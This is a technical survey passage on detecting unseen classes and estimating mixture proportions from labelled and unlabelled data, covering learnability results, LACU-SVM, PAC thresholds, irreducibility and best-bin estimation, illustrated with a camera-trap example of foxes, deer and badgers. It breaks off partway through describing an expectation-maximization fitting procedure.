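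These results leave open whether any method could be reliable without test data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if a single training algorithm, given enough labelled examples, gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error at a guaranteed rate in every situation under consideration. A situation consists of a distribution for the known classes, a distribution for the new class and the share of test data that comes from the new class.

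They proved that if every situation is possible, no algorithm can do this, except for trivial families of classifiers that cannot tell known from new. In the camera example, rejecting cell 2 is right when badgers are common and wrong when they are rare. The labelled pictures look the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on those pictures has no way to determine which rule is right.

Their proof uses a simple test. For detection to be learnable, the lowest achievable error must equal

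θ × (lowest error on known objects alone) + (1 − θ) × (lowest error on new objects alone).

For the camera, the lowest error on known animals alone is 0.10, and on badgers alone it is 0, since a rule that always answers "new" classifies every badger correctly. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, but the lowest achievable error is 0.12. The test therefore fails, and it would fail even for a learner that knew exactly what badgers look like but not how common they are.

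Fang and colleagues proved that, for ordinary fully connected neural networks, assuming that known and new objects never overlap makes learning possible only if the number of possible objects is finite. The camera example meets this condition because it has only four cells. If badgers appeared only in cells with no foxes or deer, a learner could wait until every cell that known animals use had appeared in the labelled data, then reject the others. With continuous measurements, there are always gaps between the examples, and a gap may belong to a known class or a new one.

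Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result. Non-overlap is not enough even if the learner may use any classifier at all and the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution. But they also found realistic assumptions that do suffice:

- If known and new objects are always more than some distance τ apart, a learner can accept everything within τ of a labelled example and reject the rest. It never accepts a new object, and it rejects fewer known ones as the labelled data grow.
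- If the two groups do not overlap and the density of either one is smooth, detection is also learnable.
- If the known region has no dents or holes (it is convex), that alone is not enough in two or more dimensions, but it becomes enough if the known data also have a continuous density.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties of this kind. That seems plausible for photographs of cars and dogs, but much less so for two similar diseases.

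An earlier positive result fits the same pattern. In *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021) derived a bound on the excess error that shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled examples. Their training method spreads artificial "new" examples over the regions where labelled data are missing. The bound requires the family of classifiers to include one that separates known from new objects perfectly, which no classifier can do in cell 2.

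### LACU-SVM: looking for gaps in unlabelled data

Da and colleagues' LACU-SVM assumes that classes, labelled or not, form clusters with sparse regions between them. It uses unlabelled data to find those regions. When several boundaries separate one known class from the others equally well, it favours one that runs through a sparse region close to that class, so that new classes fall outside.

For each known class k, the method trains a function f that should be positive on class k and negative elsewhere. It sets y = +1 for labelled examples of class k and y = −1 for the other labelled examples, and minimizes

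‖f‖² + C₁ Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)) + C₂ Σ max(0, 1 − |f(x)|) + C₃ [min₊ y f(x) − min₋ y f(x)].

The first term keeps the function simple, which makes the margin wide. The second, summed over labelled examples, penalizes those on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The third, summed over unlabelled examples, penalizes any inside the margin, which pushes the boundary into sparse regions. In the last term, min₊ is the smallest value of y f(x) among examples of class k, and min₋ is the smallest among the other labelled examples. Reducing the difference pulls the boundary towards class k. After training all K functions, the classifier returns the class with the highest score, or "new" if no score is above zero.

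The third term is hard to minimize because its graph has a peak at zero and slopes down on both sides. An unlabelled example can lower its penalty by moving in either direction, so a solver can get stuck in a poor solution. Da and colleagues replace this penalty with an approximation that is the difference between two convex (upward-curving) functions. They also turn the last term into a constraint that the boundary must lie closer to class k than to the other classes by a set amount. Training usually takes only a few rounds. Each round replaces the downward-curving part of the approximation with a straight line that touches it at the current solution, then solves the resulting problem, which has a single lowest value and suits standard SVM software.

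Another constraint stops the method from putting all the unlabelled data on one side. The average score of the unlabelled data must lie between 1 and 1.3 times the average label of the labelled data. This is reasonable with five equally common known classes, where the average label is −0.6 and the average score can range from −0.78 to −0.6. But it fails with two equally common classes, because the average label is 0, so the average score must be 0 too. For the camera, the method would have to give the unlabelled pictures an average fox score of 0, as if half of them were foxes, although the true figure is 30%.

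On MNIST, Da and colleagues drew five of the ten digits at random as the known classes. They used 500 labelled images, 500 unlabelled images and 1,000 test images, and repeated the experiment for ten choices of digits. LACU-SVM had the highest macro-F1 in every case with linear boundaries. With curved boundaries it was still the best, but the plain SVM was close behind. On the newsgroups, LACU-SVM beat the plain SVM in 78 of the 100 comparisons with linear boundaries and lost in seven.

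Later tests were less favourable to LACU-SVM. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on nine datasets while evaluating their own EULAC, which estimates the test error directly. LACU-SVM had a lower average macro-F1 than the plain SVM on seven, and an extreme-value SVM that used no unlabelled data beat it on eight. When they increased the unlabelled data from 250 to 1,500 examples on three datasets, LACU-SVM's score stayed flat or fell. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but Zhou worked on both methods, which makes deliberate neglect less likely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LACU-SVM's default settings, which users cannot easily tune, do not suit every dataset.

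The camera example suggests a deeper problem with looking for sparse regions. Cell 2 is the densest part of the test data, so a method that looks for sparse regions would not flag it. The badgers can be detected only by comparing the test data with the labelled shares, which LACU-SVM never does. More unlabelled data would make the density estimate more precise but would not fix this.

In *Imbalanced Augmented Class Learning with Unlabeled Data by Label Confidence Propagation*, Ding, Liu and Zhang adapted the approach to known classes of very unequal size, where a classifier tends to mistake members of a small class for members of a larger class or the new one. Their method guesses labels for the unlabelled data and adds them to the training set. It first gives each unlabelled object a 50% probability of being new and divides the rest among the known classes whose regions contain the object.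 An object outside every region gets a 100% probability of being new. The method then passes these probabilities between nearest neighbours until they settle. Ding and colleagues report that it beat many earlier methods, especially when unlabelled data was plentiful. The initial 50% is a guess at the proportion of objects that are new, and they recommend using the true proportion where it is known.

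### A guarantee on missed new objects

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, compared the labelled and unlabelled data. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects, in which specimens of species missing from the training data would distort the scientific conclusions. They start with any anomaly detector trained on the labelled data, such as an isolation forest, and ask where to set its threshold to catch, say, 95% of new objects.

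Let F(u) be the fraction of a group of objects with an anomaly score of u or less. Because the test data are a mixture of known and new objects,

F_test(u) = θ F_known(u) + (1 − θ) F_new(u).

Labelled data give an estimate of F_known and unlabelled data give one of F_test. If θ is known, the only missing quantity follows:

F_new(u) = (F_test(u) − θ F_known(u)) / (1 − θ).

F_new(u) is the fraction of new objects that a threshold of u would miss. The method chooses the highest threshold at which this fraction is at most a target q, because a higher threshold raises fewer false alarms.

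In the camera example, suppose the detector gives a score of 1 to cells 1 and 3, where labelled animals are common, a score of 2 to cell 2, and a score of 3 to the empty cell 4.

| Threshold u | F_known | F_test | F_new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | (0.48 − 0.6 × 0.80)/0.4 = 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.76 | (0.76 − 0.6 × 1.00)/0.4 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

With q = 0.05, the method sets the threshold to 1 and raises an alarm for cells 2 and 4. It flags every badger, including those in cell 2, which no boundary drawn from labelled data alone could give grounds to reject. It also raises false alarms for 20% of the foxes and deer.

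With finite samples, F_known and F_test are only estimates. Liu and colleagues proved that if each of the two sets contains n examples, with

n > ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε²) × ((1 + θ)/(1 − θ))²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the system misses no more than a fraction q + ε of new objects. The proof starts from a standard result on how far a sample's cumulative distribution can stray from the true one, at any point. Dividing by 1 − θ magnifies both sampling errors, so each must stay below ε(1 − θ)/(1 + θ). For the camera, with δ and ε both 0.05, n comes to about 14,000. If badgers made up only 1% of the animals, it would be about 35 million. The bound is pessimistic, but rare classes are hard in practice too. On artificial data with a 1% new share and a target of 98%, the method caught 71% of new objects with 100 examples in each set and 93% with 10,000.

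The guarantee limits only how often the system misses new objects. It holds for any detector, but a bad one causes more false alarms. Suppose the camera's detector relied on the confidence of the simple model from the previous section, which is highest for the badgers in cell 4. Those badgers would get the lowest anomaly scores, so the system could catch 95% of badgers only by raising an alarm for every picture. The guarantee would hold, but the system would reject every fox and deer. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the classifier confuses foxes with deer.

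On six standard datasets, with a target of 95%, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending mostly on how well the detector separated known from new objects. The rate was higher on two image datasets. When Zhang and colleagues combined the method with an isolation forest, its average macro-F1 was lower than the plain SVM's on five of their nine datasets.

The method also needs the known share θ. If users overestimate the new share, false alarms can rise sharply, though the guarantee still holds as long as new objects tend to get higher anomaly scores than known ones. If the camera's operators assumed 50% badgers instead of 40%, the estimate of F_new at a threshold of 1 would become (0.48 − 0.5 × 0.80)/0.5 = 0.16, which is above q, so the system would again raise an alarm for everything. The camera's few possible scores exaggerate the effect, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments,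 overestimates of at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points. They suggested that users get the share from expert knowledge or by inspecting a sample of the test data, and left finding a reliable way to bound it from the data to future research.

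## The class-shift assumption and what it leaves undetermined

The guarantee on missed new objects relied on the class-shift condition, an equation that treats the test data as a mixture of new objects and known objects whose distribution has not changed since training. If θ, the share of known objects in the test data, is known, the condition determines the new class's whole distribution without any labelled examples of that class. If θ is unknown, many different distributions for the new class fit the data equally well, and choosing among them requires a further assumption.

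### Subtracting the known classes

Let P_te be the test distribution, P_kc the distribution of the known classes in the labelled data, and P_ac the distribution of the augmented class. Zhang and colleagues write the class-shift condition as

P_te = θ·P_kc + (1 − θ)·P_ac.

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier methods already relied on the known classes staying the same, but without saying so.

Rearranging the condition gives the subtraction identity:

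(1 − θ)·P_ac = P_te − θ·P_kc.

Unlabelled data provide P_te and labelled data provide P_kc, so θ is the only unknown on the right-hand side. For the camera, P_te is (0.24, 0.28, 0.24, 0.24) and P_kc is (0.40, 0.20, 0.40, 0). With θ = 0.6, the known classes account for (0.24, 0.12, 0.24, 0) of the test data, which leaves (0, 0.16, 0, 0.24). These sum to 0.40, the share of badgers, and dividing by 0.40 gives (0, 0.4, 0, 0.6), the distribution of badgers over the four cells. Since the known part is labelled, we can also compute the share of each species in every cell, which determines the best rule for the camera.

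Nobody can tabulate photographs cell by cell like this, because there are too many possible images. But the identity also holds for averages. For any function of an object, its average over the test data minus θ times its average over the known classes equals (1 − θ) times its average over the new class. Samples give good estimates of averages even when the distributions are too complicated to estimate.

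### What the condition rules out

The condition fails if the proportions of the known classes change. Suppose the test animals are 45% foxes, 15% deer and 40% badgers. Cell 3 holds 0.12 of the test data, and subtracting 0.6 × 0.40 leaves −0.12, which is impossible for a distribution. Setting θ to 0.3 avoids negative numbers, but it treats 70% of the animals as new, including two thirds of those in cell 1, which are all foxes. Zhang and colleagues give a generalized condition with a separate share for each known class, and Garg and colleagues work out when the data determine those shares.

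Known classes must also look the same at test time as in training. If some foxes grew a pale winter coat and moved to cell 4, the subtraction would count them as badgers. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) proves that an assumption sufficient for learning when appearances are fixed is not sufficient when they can change.

The unlabelled data must come from the place and time in which the classifier will be used. If the pictures came from a neighbouring wood without badgers, subtracting the known classes would leave nothing to represent badgers, however many the camera later photographs.

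The labelled data can cause the same trouble. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, point out that most work on positive-unlabelled learning assumes that the labelled examples are a fair sample of their class, that the class's share is known, or both. Bekker and Davis explain that the sample may be biased. For example, diagnosed patients are a biased sample of all patients, because whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on the severity of the symptoms and on the person's social and economic position. Similarly, if the camera's operators labelled only sharp pictures, the subtraction would count many blurred foxes as new.

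The data alone can never refute the class-shift condition, because any test data satisfy it when θ = 0 and P_ac = P_te. The −0.12 in cell 3 was a sign of a problem only because θ had been fixed at 0.6 beforehand.

### Many known shares fit the same data

The camera's operators know P_te and P_kc but not θ. They can try several values:

| θ | Left after subtraction | New share | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
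| 0 | (0.24, 0.28, 0.24, 0.24) | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.3 | (0.12, 0.22, 0.12, 0.24) | 0.70 | Yes |
| 0.6 | (0, 0.16, 0, 0.24) | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.7 | (−0.04, 0.14, −0.04, 0.24) | 0.30 | No |

At θ = 0.3, the "new class" is a mixture of four parts badgers to three parts foxes and deer. This mixture is a valid distribution, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a real species that sometimes looks like a fox and sometimes like a deer.

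Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, give a general recipe for such rival answers. Take the true θ and P_ac, and pick any number ρ between 0 and 1. Shrink the known share to ρθ and move the known objects this releases into the new class:

P_ac* = [(1 − ρ)θ·P_kc + (1 − θ)·P_ac] / (1 − ρθ).

The rival fits because its two parts add up to P_te. The known part contributes ρθ·P_kc, and the rival new class, with its share of 1 − ρθ, contributes (1 − ρ)θ·P_kc + (1 − θ)·P_ac. Their sum is θ·P_kc + (1 − θ)·P_ac. Setting ρ = 0.5 gives the θ = 0.3 row of the table.

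The known share is therefore not identifiable from labelled and unlabelled data. More data would not help, because the true share and other possible values are consistent with exactly the same P_te and P_kc. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, observe that one cannot even rule out that every test object is new.

The value of θ affects both a rule's error and which rule is best. If θ is 0.6, the rule that answers "new" in cells 2 and 4 has an error of 0.12 and misses no new animals. If θ is 0.3, the same rule has an error of 0.30 and misses 34% of the new animals. If θ is below 0.3, the best rule is to answer "new" for every animal.

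Blanchard and colleagues also proved that one useful thing does not depend on θ. Writing p for the density of each distribution, or its probability in each cell, and dividing the class-shift condition by p_kc(x) gives

p_te(x)/p_kc(x) = θ + (1 − θ) × p_ac(x)/p_kc(x).

As long as there are some new objects, the ratio on the left rises and falls with the one on the right. Objects can therefore be ranked correctly by how likely they are to be new, using how much more common they are in the test data than in the labelled data. A learner can also find the best detector for any fixed false-alarm rate by training a classifier to tell labelled objects from unlabelled ones. If the camera may reject at most 20% of foxes and deer, the best detector flags cells 2 and 4 whatever θ is. But the operators need θ to know how many badgers the detector misses, or whether 20% was a sensible limit.

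### Conditions that single out one answer

Bekker and Davis rank the usual extra assumptions for positive-unlabelled learning from strongest to weakest. These assumptions carry over to learning with augmented classes if we treat all the known classes together as the single labelled class.

The strongest assumption is that new and known objects never overlap. Every test object found where known objects occur is then a known one, and θ is the fraction of such objects. For the camera this would give 0.76, the share of cells 1 to 3, because it counts the badgers in cell 2 as known. The data can contradict this assumption, unlike the weaker ones. Without overlap, p_te/p_kc would equal θ wherever known animals occur, but it is 0.6 in cells 1 and 3 and 1.4 in cell 2. A constant ratio would not prove the assumption, though, since a new class that contains a scaled-down copy of the known distribution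 would also produce one.

A weaker assumption is that known objects occur in some region, called an anchor set, where the new class never does. The two may overlap elsewhere. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) requires the anchor set to contain at least some fixed fraction γ of the known objects. All test objects in an anchor set A are known, so θ = P_te(A)/P_kc(A). For cell 1, γ = 0.40 and θ = 0.24/0.40 = 0.6.

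The region doesn't have to be perfectly free of new objects. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, show that a stray new object or two only pushes the estimate up a little, by

(1 − θ) × (fraction of new objects in the region)/(fraction of known objects in the region).

If 5% of badgers fell in cell 1, the estimate from that cell would be 0.4 × 0.05/0.40 = 0.05 too high, or 0.65 instead of 0.6. In experiments on standard benchmarks, a classifier trained to tell known objects from unlabelled ones often gave its highest scores almost only to known objects, so a nearly pure region existed. However, the classes in those benchmarks are probably easier to tell apart than two similar diseases.

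Ramaswamy and colleagues generalize the region to a function, in a condition they call separability. It requires a function whose average over the new class is within a tolerance β of the function's lowest possible value, and whose average over the known classes exceeds that lowest value by a margin α. For the camera, let the function be 1 in cells 1 and 3 and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 0 for badgers, 0.80 for known animals and 0.48 for the test data, and 0.48/0.80 is again 0.6. The data determine θ if β = 0, and otherwise the possible error grows with β/α. Bekker and Davis find the name confusing, because "separable" often means that classes don't overlap at all, and they prefer "positive function".

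The weakest assumption on the list is irreducibility, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2010. The new class's distribution P_ac is irreducible if it is not a mixture that contains some of the known distribution P_kc, meaning that no γ > 0 and distribution Q satisfy P_ac = γ·P_kc + (1 − γ)·Q. They called such a class a "proper novelty distribution".

Under irreducibility, the true θ is the largest value that fits the data. The proof uses the ratio equation above:

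1. The last term in the equation cannot be negative, so p_te/p_kc is at least θ everywhere. No valid θ can exceed the smallest value of this ratio, and any θ up to that value leaves a valid new class.
2. Let β now stand for the smallest value of p_ac/p_kc. This is the largest share of the known distribution that the new class contains.
3. The smallest value of p_te/p_kc is then θ + (1 − θ)β.
4. Irreducibility means that β = 0, so the smallest ratio is θ itself.

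The ratio is 0.6 in cells 1 and 3 and 1.4 in cell 2. Cell 4 is excluded because it has no labelled animals. Cells 1 and 3 therefore fix θ at 0.6.

Choosing the largest θ amounts to choosing the smallest new class that can explain the data. This is partly a convention, but a result on a related problem supports it. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) studied two samples, each contaminated by objects from the other's class. They proved that only the analogous choice works for every pair of different samples, treats the two classes alike, changes smoothly as the contamination changes, and recovers the same clean classes when the contamination is small. Assuming more about the shape of the distributions can lead to a different answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues do this with a model that links the density of the new class to those of the known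 ones.

### How irreducibility can hold without an empty region

Two normal distributions show the difference between irreducibility and the region condition. Suppose both classes have standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for the known class and mean 3 for the new class. The ratio p_ac/p_kc is e^(3x − 4.5), which approaches zero as x falls but never reaches it. The new class is therefore irreducible, even though no region is completely free of new objects. The distinction makes little practical difference here, because 16% of known objects lie below −1 but only about 0.003% of new ones do.

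Now let the new class have a standard deviation of 2. The ratio has a minimum of 0.11, at x = −1, so the new class contains an 11% share of the known distribution. If the true θ is 0.6, the largest value that fits is 0.645. Moving the mean of the new class from 3 to 6 cuts the 11% to about 0.1%. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the general rule that, when the means differ, the new class is irreducible if the known class's variance is at least as large as the new one's. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues give the condition backwards in one sentence, but their example with unequal variances is right. A broad new class is a real concern, because the augmented class pools everything absent from the labelled data and may well be more varied than the known classes.

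The weaker assumption can also require more data. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that under irreducibility alone, an estimate of θ can approach the true value arbitrarily slowly. With an anchor set, the error can shrink at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

### New classes that resemble known ones

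These assumptions are least likely to hold when a new class resembles a known one. Suppose the camera's labelled pictures show only foxes, and then raccoon dogs, which look much like foxes, move in. Foxes still fall into the cells in proportions (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), while raccoon dogs fall into them in proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.2) and make up 40% of the test animals. The test proportions are then (0.68, 0.24, 0, 0.08). Their ratios to the labelled proportions are 0.85 in cell 1 and 1.2 in cell 2, so the largest θ that fits is 0.85. The operators would conclude that 15% of the animals belong to a new class, although 40% do.

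Irreducibility fails here because five eighths of the raccoon-dog distribution is a copy of the fox distribution. If raccoon dogs looked exactly like foxes, the ratio would be 1 everywhere and the new class would be undetectable. An example would be a subtype of a known disease that doctors can distinguish only with a test whose results are not in the data.

A new class that copies just one of several known classes is different. In the camera example with labelled foxes and deer, suppose 40% of the test animals are new and look exactly like foxes. The test data are (0.56, 0.20, 0.24, 0), and the ratios are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6. The largest θ that fits is 0.6, which is correct because no new animal falls in cell 3, where only deer appear. But this relies on foxes and deer staying equally common. A wood with 70% foxes, 30% deer and no new animals would give exactly the same data. Even with the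 right θ, the best rule answers "new" in cells 1 and 2, so it rejects every fox and has an error of 0.36.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) describes real cases where irreducibility fails. In one, a detector measures the energy of gamma rays from a source such as caesium-137, mixed with background radiation. The source is the known class and the background is the new one. The background covers a wider range of energies than the source, so it occurs at every energy the source emits. In another, a company has data on past buyers and wants to know how many people in a new population will buy. No set of customer characteristics makes a purchase certain, so some non-buyers have the same characteristics as buyers, whatever those are. Surveys of under-reported behaviour, such as smoking or violence by a partner, have the same problem if people of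 every kind sometimes fail to report.

Zhu and colleagues also restate irreducibility in a form that is easier to judge. Each object in the test data has some probability of belonging to a known class, and the highest of these probabilities equals the true θ divided by the largest θ that fits. Irreducibility holds exactly when this ratio is 1, which means that some objects almost certainly belong to a known class. A fox in cell 1 meets this condition when the new animals are badgers. If they are raccoon dogs, even the most fox-like picture is a fox only 71% of the time (0.6/0.85).

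### Whether a practitioner can check

No test that uses only the labelled and unlabelled data can confirm irreducibility, because an irreducible new class with θ = 0.6 and a reducible one with θ = 0.3 can produce identical data. Yao and colleagues note that in practice, checking the assumption would take a sample of the new class, which the learner lacks.

The data can still put a limit on θ. Blanchard, Lee and Scott give a lower bound on the new share that holds with a chosen confidence for any distributions. The bound holds even if the new class is not irreducible, because the true share can then only be larger. With enough pictures, the camera's operators could safely say that at least about 40% of the animals are new.

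An upper bound on the new share is much harder to get. Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved that outside finite cases like the four cells, no useful upper bound works for every distribution, even if the new class is irreducible. For example, the new class might look exactly like the known ones except in a region that contains one known object in a million. Such a class is irreducible, but a sample of a few thousand objects would almost never reveal the difference.

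A small amount of labelling can settle more than any further analysis of the same data. Zhu and colleagues prove that if s is the highest probability of being a known object within some region, then

θ = s × (smallest value of p_te/p_kc in that region).

Irreducibility is the special case where the region covers all known objects and s = 1. In the raccoon dog example, someone who found that 71% of the animals in cell 1 were foxes could multiply 0.71 by 0.85 to recover θ = 0.6. In the badger example, if someone checks 100 random test pictures from cell 1 and finds only foxes, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of the animals there are foxes. This puts θ between 0.58 and 0.60, apart from errors in estimating the ratio. Labelling 100 test pictures from all the cells would give θ only to within about ten percentage points. The approach needs someone who can recognize a new object, which is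 easy for badgers but may not be for a disease that nobody has yet described.

Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, replace irreducibility with an assumption that can be tested on the data, for example that size and time of night are unrelated among badgers. If the operators subtract too few foxes and deer, the remainder is a mixture of species that differ in both size and habits, so size and time become related. The operators can therefore look for the value of θ at which the relationship disappears. The equation for θ is quadratic and can have two solutions, and choosing between them may require comparing other features. Hirose and colleagues then test whether the two features are fully independent in the remainder, and the test works even when θ is an estimate. Failing this test is a clear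 warning about the assumption, although passing it is not proof. They say that no comparable test exists for irreducibility. Finding two such features is probably the hard part, because most measurements of the same animal or patient are related.

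## Estimating how much of the test data is new

If the new class is irreducible, the known share θ equals the smallest value of p_te/p_kc. Computing this value requires the exact distributions, but in practice only samples are available. Mixture proportion estimation means estimating θ from samples of known objects and unlabelled test objects.

### Why the smallest ratio fails on samples

Counting works well for the four cells of the camera example because each holds many pictures. But suppose the operators have 1,000 labelled and 1,000 test pictures, and a finer measurement that cuts cells 1 and 3 into 200 narrow slices. Each slice then holds about 4 labelled pictures and 2.4 test pictures on average. By chance, about 18 slices contain no test picture, so the smallest ratio is 0 and the resulting estimate is that every animal is new. When there are many noisy ratios, the smallest is usually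 too low by chance.

Wider slices reduce the noise but cause the opposite error. Merging cells 1, 2 and 3 gives a ratio of 0.76, the same answer as assuming that new and known animals never overlap. An estimator has to find a region large enough for reliable counts that contains almost no new objects. This is hard for photographs, because nobody knows in advance which combinations of thousands of pixel values form such a region.

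Blanchard, Lee and Scott's original estimator compares regions, allowing for sampling error in each. It converges to the right answer, but Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that nobody can compute it in practice. Scott later showed that simple regions such as balls are enough, but the number of steps still grows like N^d, where N is the number of examples and d the number of features. With 2,000 examples and ten features, that is about 10³³ steps.

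A simpler method chooses the θ that makes θ·P_kc match P_te as closely as possible. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) warns that this tends to overestimate θ when the classes overlap. For the camera, the squared difference is smallest at θ = 0.69. Known-class data in cell 1 would then make up 0.28 of all the test data, but the cell holds only 0.24. A correction by du Plessis and colleagues rules out any θ for which θ·P_kc exceeds P_te anywhere, which brings the estimate back to 0.6.

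### The kernel estimator

Ramaswamy and colleagues compare smoothed distributions instead of counting objects in cells. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two objects are, typically near 1 for almost identical objects and near 0 for very different ones. The kernel mean embedding of a distribution gives, for any point, its average similarity to objects from that distribution. It acts as a smoothed profile, and a sample average estimates it well. The method works as follows:

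1. Pick a candidate value for θ. Subtract that multiple of the known profile from the test profile, and divide by one minus the candidate. If the candidate is right, the result is the new class's profile.
2. Find the nearest profile that a real distribution could have. The method builds such profiles from the examples themselves, with weights that are never negative and sum to one.
3. Measure the distance between the two profiles. With unlimited data, it is zero for every candidate up to the true θ. Above that, it grows, because the subtraction leaves negative amounts.
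4. Search for the candidate at which the distance starts to grow.

If the camera's kernel is 1 for two pictures in the same cell and 0 otherwise, a profile is the list of four cell proportions. The distance is 0 at θ = 0.6, 0.11 at 0.65 and 0.27 at 0.7.

With real samples, the distance is slightly above zero even for candidates that are too low. The method therefore looks for the point where the slope of the distance curve first exceeds a threshold. It searches over λ = 1/(1 − θ) instead of θ because the slope never decreases as λ increases, so each step can halve the remaining range.

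The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, so four times as much data halves it. This rate requires the separability condition with zero tolerance and a threshold within a range that depends on the unknown θ, so in practice users set the threshold by rule of thumb. In tests on six standard datasets, with 400 to 3,200 examples, the method did at least as well as earlier estimators on five.

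The method is harder to apply to large image collections. It compares every pair of examples, so 10,000 images require 100 million similarities, and similarity between raw pixels is a poor guide to what a picture shows. Zhang and colleagues therefore first train a classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled data, then run the kernel estimator on its output probabilities. They found this more accurate than using the original features.

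The shortcut is valid because the class-shift condition also holds for scores. Whatever function produces the scores, the test scores are a mixture of known and new scores with the same θ. A bad function can at worst give different objects the same score, which merges them as cells 1 to 3 were merged, and merging never lowers the smallest ratio. Given enough data, a poor classifier can therefore make the estimate of θ too high but not too low.

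### Best bin estimation

Garg and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on mixture proportions, count the scores directly. Their method, best bin estimation, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data to tell labelled known objects from unlabelled ones, so that a high score means "probably known".
2. Score the rest of the data, which the classifier has not seen.
3. For each cutoff c, compute q_kc(c) and q_te(c), the fractions of known and test objects that score at least c.
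4. Choose a cutoff and return q_te(c)/q_kc(c) as the estimate of θ.

For the camera, the ideal classifier gives its highest score to cells 1 and 3, a lower score to cell 2 and zero to cell 4. The ratio for the top bin, cells 1 and 3, is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6. Adding cell 2 raises it to 0.76, and adding cell 4 as well raises it to 1.

The choice of cutoff matters because a very small bin can have a low ratio by luck. The method therefore picks the cutoff with the smallest upper confidence limit, which is the ratio plus

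(1/q_kc(c)) × [√(ln(4/δ)/(2n_te)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2n_kc))],

where n_te and n_kc are the numbers of held-out test and known objects and δ is the chance of error that the user accepts. (The published version enlarges this term slightly, and its pseudocode swaps the two fractions in one line.) Suppose there are 1,000 of each and δ is 0.1. The top bin has a limit of 0.6 + 0.11 = 0.71. A tiny bin with five known pictures and two test pictures has a ratio of 0.4, but its limit is about 17.6, so the method ignores it.

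If some cutoff leaves only known objects above it, the error shrinks at the rate 1/√n. A few new objects above the cutoff push the estimate up by the amount given in the previous section. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the method to estimate a proportion needed to train a system that writes X-ray reports. It describes the rule as taking the smallest ratio, without the confidence term. An implementation that follows this description could select a small bin whose ratio is low only by chance.

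Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on data with a true θ of 0.5. The table gives the average absolute error. The combined method, described below, alternates best bin estimation with retraining.

| Task | Best bin | Combined method | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | 0.176 | 0.078 | 0.331 |
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
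| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.022 |

In the CIFAR-10 rows, the two classifier-based methods use a ResNet, a standard image network. The kernel method uses a 50-number summary of each image, computed without the labels, instead of classifier outputs, so Zhang and colleagues' version of it can perform better than these rows show.

The best-bin column also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because Garg and colleagues stopped training when the classifier was most accurate on truly labelled data. A user without labelled new objects can't do that. The stopping point matters because a large network eventually memorizes the unlabelled examples and gives low scores even to the known objects among them, which makes the estimate worse.

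The combined method avoids this by repeatedly estimating θ with best bin estimation, dropping that fraction of the unlabelled examples (those that look most like known objects), and training for one more pass on the labelled examples against the remaining unlabelled ones. It needed no special stopping point. But when Garg and colleagues used a simple fully connected network on the first task, the combined method's error was 0.225, worse than the 0.177 for best bin estimation alone. The method helps little when the network separates the classes badly.

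### A density-ratio model for overlapping classes

Both estimators need some region where new objects are almost absent. The 2025 method of Liu and colleagues, who also gave the recipe for rival answers in the previous section, instead assumes a particular relationship between the classes:

f_k(x) = f₀(x) × exp(α_k + β_k·φ(x)).

Here f₀ is the density of one known class, which the model does not restrict, and f_k is the density of any other class, including the new one. The function φ(x) is a list of features that the user chooses, often the measurements themselves. The numbers α_k and β_k describe how class k differs from the known class. The two normal distributions in the previous section, with means 0 and 3 and equal spread, fit this form exactly, since the ratio of their densities is e^(3x − 4.5).

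This assumption determines θ because it rules out the rival answers. A rival new class includes some known objects, so with one known class, its ratio to f₀ is a constant plus an exponential rather than an exponential alone. In the normal example, the true ratio falls towards zero on the left, while a rival's ratio levels off at the share of known objects in it. The argument holds even when the classes overlap.

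Liu and colleagues fit the model by expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and updating the model:

1. Start with a guess at every class's share of the test data and at the α_k and β_k.
2. For each test object, use the current model to compute the probability that it belongs to each class.
3. Set each class's share to the average of its probabilities over the test data.
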